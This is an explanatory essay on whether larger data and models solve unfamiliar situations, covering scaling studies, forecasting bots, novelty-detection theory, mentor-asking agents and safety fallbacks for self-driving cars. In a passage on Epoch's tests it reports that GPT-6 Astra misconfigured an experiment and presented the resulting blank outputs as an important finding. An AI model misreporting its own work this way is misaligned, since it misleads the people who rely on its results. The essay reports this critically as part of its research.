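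*Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined rare situations more directly, by collecting 4 million driving demonstrations and sorting them into 23 types of scenario. Adding a small amount of data on a rare type considerably improved the model's driving in it. With enough data overall, the model also handled new combinations of scenes and manoeuvres. These results support the scalers' first two mechanisms, but only for rare types that the engineers had already listed.

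For robots, the variety of the training data matters more than the amount. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, gathered over 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Success in new places and with new objects followed a power law in the number of places and objects in the training set. Beyond a certain number of demonstrations in one place, further demonstrations there hardly helped. In one afternoon, four people gathered enough data for robots to succeed at two tasks about 90 percent of the time in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects.

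In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence went from single actions to whole chores. Its two-armed wheeled robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered. The team had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots from roughly 100 homes, but these supplied only 2.4 percent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest included data from other kinds of robot and images from the web. As the team increased the number of training locations from 3 to 104, performance in new homes rose until it about matched that of a model trained on data from the test homes. Without the web data, the robot did worse when people asked it to handle kinds of object missing from its robot data.

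A 90 percent success rate is impressive in an unfamiliar kitchen but far too low for a robot carrying boiling water past a child. Reducing failures from one in ten to one in 10,000 with more data alone would take a million times as much data if the exponent is 0.5. A robot maker with 1,000 teams of four could repeat Lin and colleagues' afternoon of data collection a million times in a little under three years. If the exponent is 0.3, the same teams would need about 27,000 years. Both figures assume that a curve fitted to frequent failures also holds for rare ones, which is uncertain because rare failures may have other causes, such as a sensor that cannot detect glass.

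Rodchenko and colleagues suggest predicting where more data will help by asking whether the patterns in the data are stable over time and at different levels of detail. Languages change slowly and have rules that recur across sentences and documents, so translation has improved greatly with scale. They think driving benefits too, because growing sensor logs capture more rare events. Misinformation is a poor candidate, because its authors change their methods and nobody knows which examples would predict their next method. By this test, scale should help a car more with rare weather and odd vehicles than with people trying to fool it.

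Rodchenko and colleagues also listed robust reasoning among the problems that more data would not solve, and most of the experts they consulted blamed the design of the models and learning algorithms. Their examples came from models of late 2024, and models have since solved research problems in mathematics that had no published solution. That progress weakens the claim that reasoning is a limit, but the experts may still be right about the cause, since developers changed their training methods as well as adding data.

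### Predicting events after the end of training

Forecasting tournaments test the scalers' third mechanism, reasoning about a new case when it arrives, because a model cannot have memorised an event that takes place after its training ends. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems, or bots. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that a bot is usually a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, with tools and advice on when to start helper models.

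*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' score against the professionals for each season, in points per question. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
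| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer of 2026 each team had ten members, and the professionals led by 0.26 points. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. This doesn't prove the teams were equal, because the implied standard error is about 3 points and the true difference could be some 6 points in either direction. But it is very unlikely to be close to the 20 points of a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

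The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, and Agence France-Presse reported that no AI had won it before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that machines are equal to human forecasters. Still, de Neufville has withdrawn a claim made a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

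These results count against the idea that a model fails once the world differs from its training set. However, the bots look up new information rather than relying on old knowledge. De Neufville describes one that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The bots start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for the latest news. This works well for the next election because similar elections have happened before. But an event with no precedent has no base rate, and a tournament score averaged over many questions shows little about how well the bots forecast the few events of this kind.

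A forecaster can also spend half an hour on a question and make up for one bad answer with fifty good ones, while a car has perhaps a second to react before it reaches the unicycle.

### Ability rises faster than reliability

Much of the scalers' evidence concerns a model's best performance rather than its reliability. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 99.9 percent, but the chance that all eight succeed is only $0.6^8$, or 1.7 percent. A developer who reports the best of eight attempts can truthfully say that the agent solves the task, but a customer who needs it done eight times will almost certainly see a failure.

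Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks for consistency between runs, tolerance of small changes, predictability of failures and severity of the harm from failures. They found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, found a more encouraging trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They tested models on a range of mostly software tasks and measured each task's length by how long it took people. The task length at which models succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was roughly five times shorter but was growing at a similar pace. At that pace, models would succeed 80 percent of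 the time on a given task about 16 months after they succeeded half the time.

Safety-critical work needs much higher success rates, which can be estimated from the same figures. METR fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. If making tasks five times shorter raises success from 50 to 80 percent, the curve reaches 99 percent only for tasks about 200 times shorter than those completed half the time, and 99.99 percent for tasks about 44,000 times shorter. If the task length that models can handle doubles every seven months, they would reach 99 percent on a given length of task about four and a half years after reaching 50 percent, and 99.99 percent after about nine years. These estimates extrapolate far beyond anything METR measured, and progress may be faster or slower. They suggest that reliability keeps improving with ability, but that very high reliability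 comes years after models first succeed half the time.

Scalers reply that slow improvement feels sudden to users because a tool becomes useful once they no longer have to correct it constantly. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) describes this effect. Before Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Anthropic's coding agent needed correction too often to save much time. With the new model, its first result was generally right. This is one programmer's experience, but it shows reliability improving along with ability in practical work.

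A model doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful to a programmer, because tests and reviewers catch many of the remaining errors. Carchidi argues that since about 2023 organisations have done much of the work of making models usable, by reorganising around the models' poorly understood weaknesses. So when an office reports that a model works well, the staff deserve some of the credit.

### Work that no program can grade

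AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding, partly because a program can grade the answers, which lets developers train a model on the results of millions of attempts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks like these and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, they asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected all the resulting papers without hesitation. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they question how far success on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones.

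Epoch AI tested the same question by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information in a chart.

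One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes is especially relevant to unfamiliar situations. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra could run the experiment but misinterpreted an unexpected result that it had caused.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

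Scalers can point out that a test like this leaves out some of their successes. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers remove tasks once a model can do them, the remaining ones will always make models look unready. Scores on open-ended work are also rising. When the Center for AI Safety launched its Remote Labor Index, human judges found that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of a set of real freelance projects as well as a paid professional, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, partly because of better supporting software. The projects include architecture, video and graphic design, which no program can grade reliably.

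That is a sixfold rise in successes, which is useful for judging where AI is heading. But failures fell only from 97.5 to 84.2 percent, and that figure matters more to somebody who has to rely on AI's work now.

Driving is harder to check automatically than mathematics but easier than graphic design. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, so engineers can let a model practise millions of times. But no program can confirm that the simulated people behave like real ones, particularly for vehicles that nobody has yet observed. Real traffic is a reliable test, but the result comes only after the car has acted. Proponents of scaling can expect steady gains from practice in simulation, and slower ones where the simulator is wrong about people.

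In forecasting and programming, where a single mistake usually does little harm, scale may already have reduced failures enough to refute the third premise. The published scaling studies don't settle the question for severe failures in self-driving cars, because they measure average prediction error and simulated performance, and severe crashes are too rare to affect either much. Waymo's record on public roads is more direct evidence, though it reflects the whole system, and the learned model is one part of that.

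Larger models also fail differently. Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) finds that the best models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model fully solved 3 percent of 91 office tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several sources. A reviewer who has just approved fifty good reports is less likely to make that comparison on the next one.

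## Recognising unfamiliar situations and acting cautiously

A system in an open world could be wrong about many things and still be safe if it recognised the situations it couldn't handle and did something harmless instead. Declining to answer, handing over to a person and taking a safe default action are all forms of abstention. The fourth premise is that nobody can rely on a learned model to recognise these situations and abstain.

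Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that the system catches 99 percent of these and abstains, and that half of those it misses cause harm. Of a million decisions, 1,000 are unfamiliar, the system misses ten, and five cause harm. With no detection, 500 would cause harm, and with a catch rate of 90 percent, 50 would. Whether five is tolerable depends on the application. A program that sorts a firm's invoices might take a year to make a million decisions, but a car that makes ten a second takes about 28 hours.

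### From a score to an alarm

Novelty detection, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, gives each input a score for familiarity and raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold. The simplest score uses numbers that a classifier already computes. For each label $k$ the network outputs a number $f_k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The score is the largest share:

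$$E = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_c e^{f_c}}.$$

Suppose the car's network is given an image of the electric unicycle and outputs 6 for "pedestrian", 2 for "bicycle" and 0 for each of its other four labels. The score is then about 0.97.

To set the threshold, engineers run the network on familiar photographs that it did not train on. If they can accept false alarms on 5 percent of familiar inputs, they choose the score that 5 percent of these photographs fall below. With 10,000 photographs, that is roughly the 500th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the unicycle passes as familiar.

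The softmax score depends only on the differences between the outputs, so if all six were lower by 5, the score would still be 0.97, even though the network had found much weaker evidence for every label. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also describes an energy score, $\log \sum_c e^{f_c}$, which would drop from 6.0 to 1.0. Other detectors measure how far the input is from the nearest training examples in the network's internal representation.

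Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, so a detector that reacts to every difference raises needless alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to detect only the shifts that make a model less accurate, for models that classify rows of a table. For each batch of new rows, the last part of the network is briefly retrained to contradict its own predictions on that batch while still classifying some familiar rows correctly. The loss on the familiar rows stays high if the new batch is also familiar, because the two demands conflict, but drops if the batch is very different, because they hardly interfere.

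Nguyen and colleagues first repeat this on $K$ familiar batches to get a record of normal losses. They raise an alarm when a new batch's loss falls in the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of that record. The false-alarm rate is then at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, or 6 percent with $\alpha = 0.05$ and 99 batches. On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and raised false alarms less often on harmless ones. However, the comparison used a setting they had tuned with known examples of the shifts. Their proof that the method detects a shift covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it.

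Engineers building novelty detectors can use plenty of familiar examples to limit false alarms, but they have no sample of future novelties to help them limit misses.

### Novelties that look familiar

The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its classes apart. If a new object differs from known ones in some other way, the network's representation doesn't capture the difference, and no choice of threshold for flagging novelty can fix that.

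For example, a network might have learned to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians by detecting two large wheels. If nothing in its training required it to represent a small wheel between a person's feet, it may give a unicycle rider almost the same internal representation as a pedestrian. The distance to the nearest training example is then close to zero, and a threshold low enough to flag the unicycle rider would also flag nearly every pedestrian.

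The usual remedy is to train on more varied data, which tends to make the network represent more features. A large model trained on web images may well represent the small wheel. But the National Academies see no guarantee that the training data will vary in all the ways that future novelties do.

Testing a detector is difficult for a similar reason. Once engineers have pictures of a novelty, they usually want to train on them, and then it is no longer novel. They can hold some novelties back and count how many the detector catches, but that result applies to future novelties only if the held-back ones are representative. According to the National Academies, nobody can check this before deployment. Engineers therefore cannot establish the 99 percent in the example above in advance.

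A model can also fail on inputs that are not new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a model that detects traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training set, because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An out-of-distribution detector that only compares inputs with the training set has no basis for flagging that last sign.

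### When novelty detection can be learned

Fang and colleagues asked whether any method could learn to detect novelties from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a method's expected error approaches the best achievable as it trains on more familiar examples. The method must do this for every pair of familiar and novel distributions in a specified collection.

If the collection includes every possible pair of distributions, no method succeeds, partly because the two distributions in a pair can overlap. For instance, a blurred upright figure could be a pedestrian or a unicycle rider. The best response depends on how common unicycles are, which can't be learned from a training set without unicycles.

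Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap between familiar and novel inputs, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough network then suffices. Digital photographs meet this condition, but the number of possible images at the size used in ImageNet studies has more than 360,000 digits, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one. This measure involves no threshold, so better thresholds would not solve the problem.

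Novel inputs are easier to detect if a gap separates them from familiar ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers the case where every novel input is more than some distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar input. Anything within $\tau$ of a training example must then be familiar, so a detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. If the size of that region has a known limit, engineers can also calculate in advance how many examples they need. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that without a gap or some other added assumption, detection can be impossible even when the two kinds of input never overlap and the number of training examples is unlimited.

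Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable for such "far" novelties, for example pictures of textures shown to a model trained on handwritten digits. They left "near" novelties, which resemble the familiar inputs in content or style, as an open question. An electric unicycle is a near novelty, and a lazy network may represent it the same way as a familiar input.

### False alarms and missed novelties

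A threshold can also go out of date. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10 percent of familiar inputs gave them on 19.4 percent, because the familiar inputs had changed slightly since training. Engineers could reset the threshold using the new inputs, but without labels they cannot tell whether an unusual input is a changed version of something familiar or something new.

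Balachandran uses a version of the two-world argument from learning theory to derive an exact limit from this ambiguity. World A has no novelties, but its familiar inputs have drifted, so more of them get unusual scores. In world B the familiar inputs are unchanged, but a share $\pi$ of all inputs are novelties, whose scores are distributed exactly like those of the most unusual share $\alpha$ of familiar inputs. The drift in world A is just large enough to make the two streams of inputs identical.

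In both worlds, a share $\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)$ of the inputs falls in the unusual range. All of them are familiar in world A, so a detector that promises a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ may flag only a share $\alpha$ of the stream. It must behave the same way in world B, where it therefore catches at most the following share of the novelties:

$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

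With false alarms limited to 10 percent, this ceiling is 91.7 percent if novelties make up 1 percent of inputs, 69.0 percent if they make up 5 percent, and 52.6 percent if they make up 10 percent.

In the earlier example, one decision in 1,000 was unfamiliar. To guarantee catching 99 percent of these in the worst case, the engineers would have to accept false alarms on about 9 percent of familiar decisions. That is about 90,000 false alarms per million decisions to catch 990 unfamiliar ones. If they allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 familiar decisions, the guarantee would drop to about 50 percent, and the same million decisions could cause 250 harms instead of five.

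The limit applies only to guarantees that must hold in both worlds, and many novel inputs look quite different from unusual familiar ones. Labels also remove the limit, because someone who checks which alarms were real can find out which world they are in. Balachandran's own method for resetting the threshold without labels kept false alarms to 4.2 percent on average and typically caught about two thirds as many novel inputs as a detector with the ideal threshold.

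Novelty detectors that learn from unlabelled inputs can get worse with use. Some store inputs that seem novel and compare each new input with them. When real novelties were rare and arrived in bursts, familiar inputs soon made up over 90 percent of the stored collection. Each mistaken entry made similar familiar inputs look more novel, so the detector stored those too.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

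Detecting an unfamiliar situation is useful only if the system then responds sensibly. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut sets out a research programme that treats distribution shift as inevitable and aims for agents that detect it, then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter might later find a vase there. Its training leaves open whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it should ask.

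Most learning algorithms would deal with an unfamiliar situation by trial and error. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which until it tries one, and by then it is too late to use what it has learned.

An agent that can ask a mentor does not have to make that attempt. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that at each step either acts or asks the mentor to demonstrate the right action. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it over all $T$ steps is

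$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_T.$$

An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps. The usual guarantees in learning theory are too weak here because they concern the average error rate. An algorithm that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million has a falling error rate, but any of those mistakes might kill someone. Plaut and colleagues instead want the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero.

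They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for some constant $L$

$$|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

With $L = 0.01$, for instance, reusing the mentor's action from a situation two units away adds at most two percentage points of risk.

Even under this assumption, they prove that in general an agent must either ask the mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. But if the mentor follows a rule from a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as $T$ grows.

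*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method, in which the agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its situation is close to one where the mentor has already helped, and otherwise asks the mentor for help. Plaut also reports a theorem that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both still approach zero in environments where an action can permanently change everything that follows.

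Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm has to compute exactly how similar two situations are, which is unrealistic. A lazy network can badly misjudge this similarity. If it represents a unicycle rider as a pedestrian, for example, the agent has no reason to ask. The theorems are therefore good evidence that asking works once an agent has recognised that a situation is new, but they assume, contrary to the fourth premise, that the agent can recognise this.

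A video game experiment suggests that this assumption matters. An agent had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level, and it kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared rules for when to do so. Handing over when the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked fairly well, and so did handing over at random with a small probability at each step. More sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those the detectors were designed for.

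### Pessimism about events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without a list of them. It starts with a large collection of possible models of the world, each with a probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At each step it takes the most probable models until together they cover a share $\beta$ of the total, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan $\pi$ whose expected reward $V$ is best under the least favourable of these models $\nu$:

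$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}.$$

The agent defers to a mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, and it may also defer when the mentor seems likely to achieve much more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a collision with an electric unicycle. The collection contains a model that agrees with the true world until $E$ occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ occurs, no observation can favour the true model over this one, so if $\beta$ is high enough, the pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

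If that model has an initial probability of $w_E$, then with probability at least $1 - (1-\beta)/w_E$ the agent will never be the first to cause $E$. For $w_E = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.9999$, this bound is 99 percent. If $w_E$ is one in a million, the same bound requires $\beta = 0.99999999$.

The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it, which makes the theorem unusually relevant to an open world. But it assumes that the agent's collection contains the true model of the world, and the calculation is practical only for very simple collections. The theorem also applies to harmless events, so a sufficiently pessimistic car wouldn't overtake an electric unicycle until its mentor had done it once. Nor does it protect against disasters that the mentor causes.

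### Caution in language models

A chatbot can easily abstain by replying that it doesn't know. Plaut and colleagues tested whether language models contain the information needed to do this. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. This probability was close to the true chance of being right in models trained only to predict text, but not in models trained further as chat assistants. In both kinds, however, answers with higher probabilities were more often correct, particularly in the more capable models. Even an inaccurate probability can therefore be useful. If a model always gave 0.9 to its correct answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones, a threshold of 0.85 would separate them.

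Simple instructions can also make models more cautious. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, and another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of being reminded to be careful, so some of the improvement may have come from the reminder.

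Both experiments are evidence against the strongest form of the fourth premise, since a language model's probabilities give some warning of its errors and a simple instruction can make it more careful. But a multiple-choice question is an easier case than the unicycle, because a model that mistakes the rider for a pedestrian may produce no signal of the error.

### When stopping is dangerous

Without a mentor, an agent needs some action that is safe in every situation. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume that the agent can always abstain and earn exactly zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, although the reward cannot fall faster than a fixed rate as situations become less familiar. The agent can therefore experiment in fairly familiar situations, where losses are limited, and abstain in the others. Over time its average result approaches the best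 possible. But the bound on its losses grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it is most meaningful when there are few. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee a good average. The agent can stay safe by always abstaining, but then it never finds out whether acting would have been better.

A car on a motorway has no action that is guaranteed to do no harm. If it stops in its lane, the next car may hit it. If it hands control to a human driver at 120 kilometres an hour, it travels 33 metres every second until the driver takes over. Driverless taxis that stop in traffic cause similar problems for other people, even at low speeds.

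The earlier example shows how this changes the value of an alarm. Suppose the detector still catches 990 of the 1,000 unfamiliar decisions in a million, but also gives false alarms on 1 percent of the familiar ones. That makes 10,980 alarms, of which 9 percent are real. Since half of the unfamiliar decisions would cause harm if the car carried on, ignoring an alarm leads to harm about 4.5 percent of the time, and stopping is better only if it is less dangerous than that. If one stop in 100 caused a crash, there would be about 110 crashes from stopping and five harms from unfamiliar decisions the detector missed, compared with 500 harms without a detector. If one stop in 20 caused a crash, the total would be 554, which is worse than having no detector.

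The National Academies recommend responses that fall between carrying on as normal and stopping. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may allow the camera to recognise the object. At night, the car could also turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should leave it a very wide margin. These responses are much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so a car can use them even when most of its alarms are false.

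## Making a safe system out of fallible learned parts

Slowing down for an object that the camera can't identify makes a car safer without making its model more accurate. The fifth premise is that the rest of the system can't do enough to compensate for the model's failures. A car's safety depends on how often it hurts someone, so a car with an unreliable model can still be safe. Engineers can limit where the car drives, add other sensors, let a simple program overrule the model, and retrain the model when something new turns up.

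### Limiting where the system works

The National Academies give the example of a driving system that works only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Within this operating domain, the model rarely has to handle pedestrians and never has to handle snow or junctions with traffic lights. But the system has to detect when the car is leaving the domain. It can use satellite positioning to establish that the car is on a freeway, but to detect fog it needs the camera and probably another learned model, which makes its own errors.

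Suppose one in every 100 hours of driving is foggy, the detector misses the fog one time in 100, and the car has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal crash for each hour it drives in undetected fog. The detector's misses then cause a fatal crash about once in ten million hours. That rate is good for most machines, but it is 100 times what the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure in an airliner.

To build a detector that recognizes when a system is leaving its domain, engineers try to collect examples of every way out, such as dusk, drizzle and exit ramps. This is easier than collecting examples of unknown novelties, and a second team can gather its own examples as a check. But the National Academies find that, as with novelty detectors, nobody can confirm before deployment that the examples are complete.

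Once the domain is stated, engineers can also divide it into scenarios, such as merging or passing a parked lorry, and set an accuracy target for each. They can then collect extra data for a rare but dangerous scenario, so that training doesn't raise average accuracy by lowering accuracy in that scenario. This doesn't help with situations that nobody has thought to list, such as an electric unicycle on the freeway.

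### Three channels and one shared cause

Engineers often get high reliability from mediocre parts by using several of them. Suppose a car has three separate channels for detecting obstacles and brakes if any of them reports one. Each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same obstacle is

$$(10^{-3})^3 = 10^{-9},$$

or one in a billion. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as mud across the front of the car. The chance becomes

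$$0.01 \times 10^{-3} + (0.99 \times 10^{-3})^3 \approx 10^{-5},$$

or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a fourth channel would make almost no difference. To get back to about one in a billion, the engineers would have to cut the shared portion of the misses from 1 percent to about one in a million. Extra channels also bring extra false alarms, because any one of them can stop the car.

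An unfamiliar situation is a shared cause of exactly this kind, even though no part has broken. Suppose the three channels are camera models of different designs, all trained on the same million photographs. One encounter in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and in those each model misses the obstacle half the time. In familiar encounters each misses about one obstacle in 2,000. Each model's overall miss rate is still one in 1,000, and within any one kind of encounter the misses are independent. Yet the chance that all three miss is

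$$0.001 \times 0.5^3 + 0.999 \times 0.0005^3 \approx 1.25 \times 10^{-4},$$

or one in 8,000. An engineer who measured the three overall rates and multiplied them would be too optimistic by a factor of 125,000.

Replacing one camera with radar helps much more than adding another camera, because radar can detect a unicycle without earlier examples of one. If the radar misses only one obstacle in 1,000 even in unfamiliar encounters, the chance that both sensors miss the same obstacle falls to about one in four million.

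That gain can disappear when the system combines the channels' results. In the typical design that the National Academies describe, eight vision components feed modules that do this, and these modules may also be learned. If one of them was trained on streets where the camera's labels were nearly always right, it may discount a radar reading that contradicts the label "pedestrian". The separate channels then depend on a single learned part with the same gap in its training data.

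### A simple program that can overrule the model

A fallback can bypass that part by acting on sensor readings directly. Suppose a small program lets the learned planner drive only while

$$d > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, $\tau$ the delay before the brakes act, and the last term the braking distance at speed $v$ on a road with friction $\mu$. The right-hand side is the distance the car needs to stop. Many times a second, the program checks whether the planner's next command would break this condition, and if so it brakes instead. The car can stop in time from any state that meets the condition, and the program never lets it leave those states except by braking. It therefore cannot hit a stationary obstacle, however badly the planner behaves.

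Control engineers call such a collection of states a safe set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes safe sets as the traditional basis for safety in robotics and aerospace. They are especially appealing here because the proof requires no assumptions about the neural network.

The proof assumes correct values for distance and friction. At 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the program has to start braking about 17 metres before the obstacle. On ice it would need about 101 metres, so a program that assumed a dry road would start braking about 84 metres too late.

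It also assumes the obstacle stays still. A unicycle rider approaching at 40 kilometres an hour covers another 25 metres while the car reacts and stops, so the program would have to brake at about 42 metres. If it allowed for this with every person near the kerb, the car could hardly drive down a busy street. To be useful in town, the program has to predict what each person will do, so it depends again on the learned model it was supposed to guard against. *Science of Safe AI* notes that all monitoring during operation has a related limit, because the monitor has no right answer to compare against.

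### Collecting novelties and retraining

The National Academies add an "outer loop" to deal with an open world. In this loop, when cars encounter a new kind of vehicle, engineers collect examples of it, retrain the perception model and adjust how the cars plan around it.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars meets the new vehicle once a year on average, and an update arrives 60 days after the first report. The fleet will meet the vehicle about 160 more times before the update. A fleet of 10,000 would find it sooner but meet it about 1,600 times in those 60 days. After the update, every car can handle the vehicle, including cars that have never met one. Human drivers have no comparable way to share experience. But the update can't help with the encounters that come before it, so the other safeguards have to be good enough for those.

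The loop also starts only when a person or an automated check detects the novelty. If the model labels a unicycle rider "pedestrian" with high confidence and nothing goes wrong, the recording looks like thousands of others. Engineers may have to search for indirect signs, such as hard braking or conflicting camera and radar readings.

Retraining can also introduce new errors, because it can change any of the model's parameters. A model retrained to recognise unicycles may become slightly worse at recognising wheelchairs, and only new tests would reveal this. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the same difficulty in medicine, where regulators rely on clinical trials and lack good statistical tools for a model that keeps retraining as patient data arrive.

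### Why nobody can prove that a pedestrian detector works

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, including inputs that no one has tested. Another program can check the proof step by step.

Researchers have applied formal verification to neural networks, usually to prove that no sufficiently small change to an image's pixels will alter its label. The verifier tracks the whole range of possible pixel values through the network. In many networks, a unit outputs zero if its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. If the range includes both, the verifier may have to check the two cases separately, and 50 such units can produce $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. The National Academies report that the best methods had been tested only on small image collections and were orders of magnitude behind the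 perception models in use. Fog and rain also change far more of an image than such proofs allow.

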